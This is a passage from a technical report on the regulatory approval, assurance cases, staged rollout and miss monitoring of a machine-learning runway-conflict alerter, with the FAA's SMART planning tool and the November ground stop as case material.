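The supplier also can't easily avoid the limit on assurance level by placing the model inside a larger system. Bezzecchi and colleagues say EASA does not allow a lower level just because the machine-learning part is one component among several. The airport could keep a conventional alerter for the function that needs SWAL 1 and add the trained model as an extra source of warnings. It would then have to show that the extra alerts don't make controllers slower to respond to the conventional ones. EASA encourages early, non-binding technical discussions with applicants, and the assurance level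 should be the first topic.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

Europe is writing general guidance before it approves many systems, and the FAA is doing roughly the reverse. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) contains seven principles but no detailed certification rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA wants applicants to use existing methods unless these are clearly inadequate, start with functions whose failure would do little harm, and gain experience in lower-risk settings such as drones. The agency distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and will begin with learned AI. It also warns against treating AI as a person, since responsibility must remain with the people who design the system.

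The FAA settles new questions through *issue papers*, which record how one applicant will show compliance. It has also held technical meetings with industry, where it described six characteristics that an applicant should turn into requirements:

- how closely the model's output matches the expected output
- how it behaves inside and outside its operational design domain
- its expected error
- the statistical confidence in its output
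- its sensitivity to small changes in the input
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

These fit the alerter well, because its target already combines an expected error of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, and the robustness tests measure the alerter's sensitivity. The FAA is concerned that ARP6983/ED-324 puts too much emphasis on how developers work and too little on the finished model. A miss rate measured on the installed version addresses that concern, though an approver still needs the development records to check for leakage.

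The FAA would assess an alerter for its own towers under the safety management manual described earlier. The roadmap's principles could guide that assessment, but the panel would still decide whether the evidence was enough.

In the UK, the CAA set out its approach to AI in 2024, building on five principles that the government had published for all regulators: safety and robustness, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions. These principles are far less specific than EASA's numbered objectives, and the EU's AI Act does not bind UK regulators, so a UK applicant works within existing aviation rules and has to agree the details with the CAA. The CAA has long used safety cases for air traffic systems, so the form of the submission would at least be familiar.

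| Document | Latest status | What it means for an applicant |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published March 2024 | Guidance that EASA can apply through project conditions |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Proposed June 2026, comments closed in August | A sign of future guidance |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed November 2025 | Not yet binding |
| Second EASA NPA | Announced, but not among the work EASA listed in September 2026 | Should link the AI specifications to existing rules |
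| Article 108 of the AI Act | In law, extended in 2026 | Binds the Commission when it writes aviation rules |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 | Not yet a recognised means of compliance |
| FAA roadmap | Published 2024 | Principles, with details settled case by case |
| UK CAA approach | Published 2024 | Principles applied through existing rules |

### What regulators have accepted so far

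The clearest public precedent is a small function that Collins Aerospace developed to recommend an economical cruising altitude to pilots. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing. Collins and the FAA chose it as a trial because a bad recommendation would do little harm. The function is rated DAL D, the lowest level that still requires assurance, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

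Collins gave the FAA a paper on the network's design and operating conditions, its training data and process, and its test results. The two then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper. The normal requirements applied to the network in full, even though it is only one part of the software. The agreement settles what evidence Collins must provide, but it is not approval of the finished equipment, which Bezzecchi and colleagues do not report.

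The precedent is of limited help to the runway alerter. A pilot sees every recommended altitude and can reject a strange one, but the alerter shows a controller nothing when it misses a conflict. Collins also had an older algorithm that could probably supply a correct answer for any input its engineers wanted to test. The alerter's developers have only recordings and labels, and some of the labels may be wrong.

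In Europe, EASA has applied its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 paper describes guidance, proposals and research, but names no approved system. There may be approvals that neither the agency nor the applicants have publicised, but the applicant for a trained runway alerter should still expect to set the precedent.

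### Assembling the case

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with one claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each of them directly. Without this structure, an approver might receive thousands of pages of test results and not know which result supports which conclusion.

One template is *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS), which Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. The committee behind ARP6983/ED-324 drew on it. AMLAS has six stages, and each produces its own argument and evidence. The table applies these stages to the alerter, assuming that every test described so far has gone well.

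| Stage | Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | A miss rate of 1 in 1,000 keeps collisions to one in 1,000 years | Conflict records: 20 a year, of which people resolve 19 | **Weakest step:** the alerter may miss more of the conflicts that people fail to resolve |
| Requirements | The model's requirements cover the airport's hazards | Hazard analyses and the table of ten conditions | About 3% of future conflicts may be of new types |
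| Data | The recordings are complete and representative | Counts of combined conditions, and labels checked by two people | Some conflicts never entered the records |
| Training | The developers did not fit the model to the test | Training records and a sealed test set | Training and test labels may share an error |
| Verification | The model misses no more than 1 conflict in 1,000 | 2,995 sealed conflicts without a miss, stress tests, and proofs about tracks | The result is an average over 35 airports |
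| Deployment | The installed system performs as the tested one did | Repeated tests on the tower's computer, and staged conflicts | Staged conflicts are easier than real ones |

The first step is the weakest because the collision goal depends on the conflicts that people fail to resolve, and there is little evidence about those. As calculated earlier, a clean record from all 35 airports would show only that the alerter misses no more than 1 in 50 of them, which supports a claim of at most one collision in 50 years. Claiming one in 1,000 years requires assuming that the alerter does as well on these conflicts as on the rest.

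An approver could reasonably accept the alerter anyway, because the airport has one collision a year without it. Even if complacent controllers left half of the conflicts unresolved, and the alerter missed 1 in 50 of those, the airport would have only one collision every five years. That is still 200 times the collision rate the airport has set as its goal. The case should therefore state separately what the evidence has shown and what the airport expects, so that nobody later treats the expectation as a result.

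### Making reviewers look for faults

Leveson, who developed STPA, has criticised safety cases for encouraging *confirmation bias*, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, so she would rather have them look for ways it is unsafe.

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 supports her criticism. The aircraft caught fire after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, and that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

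Defenders reply that a case can include the arguments against it. In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby ask reviewers to record each doubt as a *defeater*, a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. The doubt stays in the case until the applicant resolves it by producing new evidence, narrowing the claim, or accepting the remaining risk and giving reasons. Later reviewers can see the doubt and judge the answer.

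Suppose a reviewer objects that thirty convoy tests are too few. The reviewer would be right, because even if the alerter passed all thirty, convoys alone could still use up the whole allowance of 1 missed conflict in 1,000. The airport could run 299 convoy tests. If the alerter passed them all, convoys would account for at most about 1 miss in 10,000 conflicts, a tenth of the allowance. The airport could instead exclude convoys from the operational design domain, but controllers would then need to know, whenever trucks gathered, that the alerter no longer protected them.

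Recording reviewers' doubts helps only if they notice problems and are willing to raise them. A reviewer who has never seen surface radar merge several trucks may not question the convoy tests, and one whose employer wants the contract may prefer not to. The authority should choose at least some of the reviewers, and include people who have worked with the sensors and in the tower. It could also test the reviewers, as engineers test a search by planting faults. It could have someone add ten deliberate flaws to a copy of the case, such as a miss rate per hour presented as a rate per demand, or one landing that appears in both the training and test data. If the reviewers found only six of the ten, the authority would have good reason to ask for a second review of the real case.

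## Introducing the system and watching for misses

The example airport expects its alerter to miss no more than 1 conflict in 1,000. But the conflicts that matter most, the ones people fail to resolve, are too rare for tests to confirm this before approval. The airport can limit the harm if that expectation is wrong by introducing the alerter in stages, while other protections remain in place, and by looking for misses as long as it is in use.

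### Four stages of introduction

In *shadow mode*, the new system receives live data and records its alerts, but nobody in the tower sees them. Next, controllers see the alerts as advice, and the airport keeps every existing protection. The airport then starts to rely on the system at some sites or in some conditions, and finally widens its use.

| Stage | Reason to move on | Reason to halt |
|---|---|---|
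| Shadow mode | The alerter gives a timely alert for every conflict found in other records, and no more than the expected 40 false alerts a year | It misses a conflict that a person or the old system caught |
| Advice only | Controllers act on real alerts in time, and still resolve 19 conflicts in 20 when a simulated alerter stays silent | Controllers look at the runway less, or act on alerts more slowly |
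| Limited use | No misses in the number of conflicts agreed beforehand | An unexplained miss |
| Wider use | Separate evidence for each new site and condition | More misses than a limit agreed beforehand |

Shadow mode lets analysts see which conflicts people resolve without the alerter's help, which is hard to tell once its alerts sound in the tower. But the example airport has one collision a year without an alerter, so a year in shadow mode could include a collision that the alerter would have prevented. The risk of waiting is lower at an airport that already has ASDE-X. Either airport should first replay old recordings through the alerter, then use shadow mode only for what a replay can't test, such as live data that arrives late.

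Three months of shadow mode at one airport would include about five conflicts. An alerter that missed 1 conflict in 10 would have a 59% chance of catching all five. At 35 airports, the same three months would include about 175 conflicts, and catching them all would support an upper limit of 1 miss in 59 conflicts. That would rule out a gross fault, but it wouldn't show that the alerter meets its target.

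Limited use has a similar weakness, because experience in clear weather doesn't show how the alerter performs in fog. The airport could rely on the alerter in clear weather while leaving it in shadow mode in fog. With only one fog conflict every five years, the airport would also need staged tests and records from foggier airports.

### The rollout of SMART

One actual example is the FAA's introduction of SMART, a planning tool that combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to forecast congestion and recommend changes to schedules and routes. The agency awarded Air Space Intelligence (ASI) a 12-year, $875 million contract on 22 June 2026, according to Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026). KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* reports that ASI had already built similar software for flight dispatchers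 at Alaska Airlines and other carriers.

The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, calls SMART a "planning layer" and says controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* says its purpose is to reduce delays, not to improve safety. But *DOT awards AI contract for air traffic control modernization* (Pawlyk, 2026) reports that a person familiar with ASI's systems said the technology would make the airspace safer. That claim would need its own evidence. SMART's misses would be overloads it fails to foresee, which affect safety only indirectly.

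Broderick's *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details* reported that the FAA planned to start with high-altitude airspace and expand as it validated the process. On 21 September, the agency began using SMART in a limited mode around the three main Washington-area airports (Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington). *Beyer calls on FAA to suspend AI-supported air traffic tool* (Belmore, 2026) reports that it intended to expand gradually over several months. WTVF's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* reports that by 10 November, 50 days after the start, SMART covered the airspace of all 22 centres that handle high-altitude traffic.

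The FAA says that SMART helped reroute 180 flights in the Washington trial, saving an average of 10 minutes and 80 gallons of fuel per flight. These figures measure efficiency. Even if none of the reroutes caused a safety problem, the true rate of problems could still be as high as 1 in 60 reroutes, by the rule of three. The figures also leave out any overloads that SMART failed to predict.

### The dispute over SMART

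The launch drew objections the same day. In *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA* (2026), U.S. Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, said he had learned that controllers had no say in SMART's design and no training on it before its launch. He asked the FAA to suspend it until controller feedback and independently verified stress testing had established "beyond doubt" that it was safe. Both conditions are reasonable, but no amount of feedback or testing could remove all doubt. A limit on how many overloads SMART may fail to predict would be easier to check.

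The National Air Traffic Controllers Association said it could not comment on SMART's effect on controllers because it had no part in designing, testing or implementing the system, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. The union had not opposed better planning, and in April its president, Nick Daniels, said controllers had lacked a system to help manage the airspace "before the day even begins", as AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* reports.

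Beyer later had what he called "a good conversation" with FAA administrator Bryan Bedford, which eased some of his worries, according to *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026). But on 9 October, a week after that report, he and 24 other lawmakers asked the FAA to pause SMART around Washington. Airways' *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System* reports that they said they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports. They asked whether the agency had completed a signed safety risk document, and how SMART performs in severe weather or with degraded data. The FAA told the press that it was still testing SMART, training staff and assessing the programme. On 13 October, House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the software.

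The FAA's main safeguard is that its staff review every recommendation and local managers can decline schedule changes. This protects against a bad recommendation, but not against an overload that SMART fails to forecast. The lawmakers also asked how the FAA records and evaluates decisions on SMART's advice. A record of those decisions would let the agency compare what happened after staff accepted and declined similar recommendations. To find misses, it would also have to list every overload that occurred and check whether SMART had forecast it.

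### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after SMART's expansion, radar and radio links became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres, and the FAA halted departures nationwide. The trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, and traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though the ground stop did not cause all of the cancellations, according to FAA figures in MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*.

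According to TPR's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026), ASI denied that SMART or any of its other products had caused the ground stop. Transportation officials agreed. The technical findings are stronger evidence than either statement. The FAA traced a flood of about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds to routers at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. The network stabilised when L3Harris, the contractor that runs it, blocked both sites.

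Bedford told Congress on 1 December that a technician had tried and failed to install the El Dorado router on 21 October. On 13 November the technician forced the installation through, unaware of a fault in the fibre-optic line, and messages flooded the network through a backup copper line. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports that L3Harris instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the router's maker said the device had worked as the installer configured it. The FAA's finding is still preliminary, but none of these accounts involves SMART.

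The outage is still relevant to anyone introducing an AI system. L3Harris had completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites. If "thousands" means 3,000 and none had caused an outage, the rule of three would still allow for one outage in every 1,000 upgrades. The Amarillo router had been in place for about three weeks before the flood, so a short period without trouble was poor evidence that it was safe. The failed attempt in October was a warning, and a rule requiring an explanation before a second attempt might have led someone to find the faulty line.

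Because SMART had been expanded three days earlier, investigators had another possible cause to rule out. An airport should leave time between major changes so that it can tell which one caused a problem. The FAA could also replay that afternoon's data through SMART to see whether its forecasts stay accurate when radar feeds fail, which was one of the lawmakers' questions.

### Why misses are harder to see than false alerts

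A controller who hears a false alert can look at the runway, see that nothing is wrong and report it. A miss leaves no alert in the alerter's log, so it looks the same there as a routine movement. False alerts are also far more common. At its target miss rate, the example alerter gives 40 false alerts a year and misses one conflict every 50 years, which is 2,000 false alerts for each miss.

An airport that monitors only alerts can make the system worse without noticing. If it raises the alert threshold whenever controllers complain, its monthly figures will improve even if misses increase. To count misses, the airport needs records that don't depend on whether the system gave an alert.

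Surveillance data is one such record. A program that replays the data afterwards has the full recorded path of each aircraft and vehicle, so it can find close encounters more easily than an alerter that had to predict them. But it will miss the same trucks the alerter missed if it uses the same faulty tracks, as the LaGuardia replay did.

Incident reports come from people, so they can include a truck that the sensors never tracked. People don't report every conflict, but the ones they resolve often leave traces, such as an aborted landing, a rejected takeoff or a sudden "stop" on the radio. The airport can search for these and check whether the alerter alerted in time in each case.

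A second detector, such as a camera system beside a radar-based alerter, can run permanently in shadow mode, where controllers don't hear its alerts. Whenever it alerts and the main system doesn't, a reviewer checks the recording. Forty false alerts a year would add less than one review a week.

The airport should also measure what share of misses this process finds. Someone could delete the alerts for 20 known conflicts from a copy of the log, then ask reviewers to find those conflicts using the other records. If they find only ten, the true number of misses may be about twice the number recorded.

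### Pooling the records of 35 airports

If the alerter's miss rate rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the example airport would average one miss every five years, with an 82% chance of no misses in any given year. Across 35 airports, misses would rise from 0.7 to 7 a year.

The 35 airports could agree to stop relying on the alerter after three misses in a calendar year. At a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, they would have about a 3% chance of reaching that limit in a given year. At 1 in 100, the chance would be 97%, or 68% if their records showed only half of the misses.

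This gives the airports a good chance of acting before an accident if people still resolve 19 in 20 of the conflicts the alerter misses. The chance that none of the first three misses ends in a collision is then 86%. If controllers have come to rely on the alerter and resolve only half of the conflicts it misses, that chance falls to 12.5%.

Pooling works best for a problem that affects every airport, such as a bad software update. If the miss rate rises to 1 in 100 at only one airport, the pooled total goes from 0.7 to 0.88 misses a year, which is too small a change to notice. Each airport should therefore also watch for warning signs that appear before a miss.

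Warning time is one of these signs. Suppose warning times follow a bell curve with an average of 31 seconds and a standard deviation of 5 seconds. About 1 alert in 1,500 then comes less than 15 seconds before a collision. If the average falls to 27 seconds, the share rises to about 1 in 120, or one late alert every six years at the example airport. The airport would probably notice the four-second drop within a year, because the average over a year's 20 conflicts has a standard error of 1.1 seconds. Tracking warning times won't detect conflicts that get no alert.

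### Drift

*Drift* is a change in operating conditions that makes earlier evidence less relevant, even though the software stays the same. An airport may buy fire trucks with a different shape, put up a crane that blocks a camera, or move the place where vehicles wait to cross. Suppose the alerter misses 1 convoy in 10, and a new emergency procedure raises the share of conflicts that involve convoys from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20. The alerter would then miss 1 conflict in 200 because of convoys, up from 1 in 1,000.

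Safety improvements can cause drift too. If an airport fits all its vehicles with transmitters and developers retrain the alerter on the new recordings, the model may learn to depend on the transmitters. It could then miss a truck whose transmitter has failed. Staged tests should still include vehicles with transmitters switched off.

An airport can detect many of these changes much sooner than it can detect misses, because it has about 33,000 movements a month. It can count vehicles without transmitters, tracks that split or merge, and hours of poor visibility, and compare the results with the data used for approval. Comparing each month only with the one before would not reveal a slow change, such as dirt building up on a lens. The airport can use changes in the inputs to decide which conditions to test again, although they don't prove that the miss rate has risen.

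### Changes that should reopen approval

Developers may respond to drift by retraining the model, but earlier test results are then weaker evidence of how it performs. The labels for the new recordings should not come from the current version's alerts. The retrained model should first run in shadow mode beside the current version, and reviewers should examine every case where the two disagree.

Whether a change should reopen approval depends on which part of the safety argument it could make false.

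| Change | What it could make false | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining or a new alert threshold | The measured miss rate | Reopen approval |
| Use in new conditions or at a new airport | The operational design domain | Reopen approval for the new use |
| The alerter controls stop lights as well as warning the tower | The safety assessment | Reopen approval |
| The airport removes the old alerter or a controller position | The assumption that people resolve 19 conflicts in 20 | Reopen the safety assessment |
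| A new camera, a moved radar or a new computer | The match between the tested and installed systems | Repeat the tests, and reopen approval if the results are worse |
| New vehicles or construction near a runway | The completeness of the data | Stage tests, and stop relying on the alerter in the affected area until it passes |
| An identical replacement part | Nothing, if it is really identical | Check that it works, and be ready to reverse the change |

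Small changes can also add up. If ten updates each add 1 in 10,000 to a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the rate doubles, although no single update looks serious. Testers should therefore compare each new version with the one the authority approved, as well as with the version it replaces.

The last row of the table is the easiest to misuse. Replacing the El Dorado router was routine maintenance, but the work also moved a circuit from copper to fibre. The FAA had introduced safeguards for such changes after a router problem in 2009, and Bedford told Congress he didn't think they had been effective, according to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*. Before an airport treats a replacement as identical, someone other than the installer should check what else is changing.
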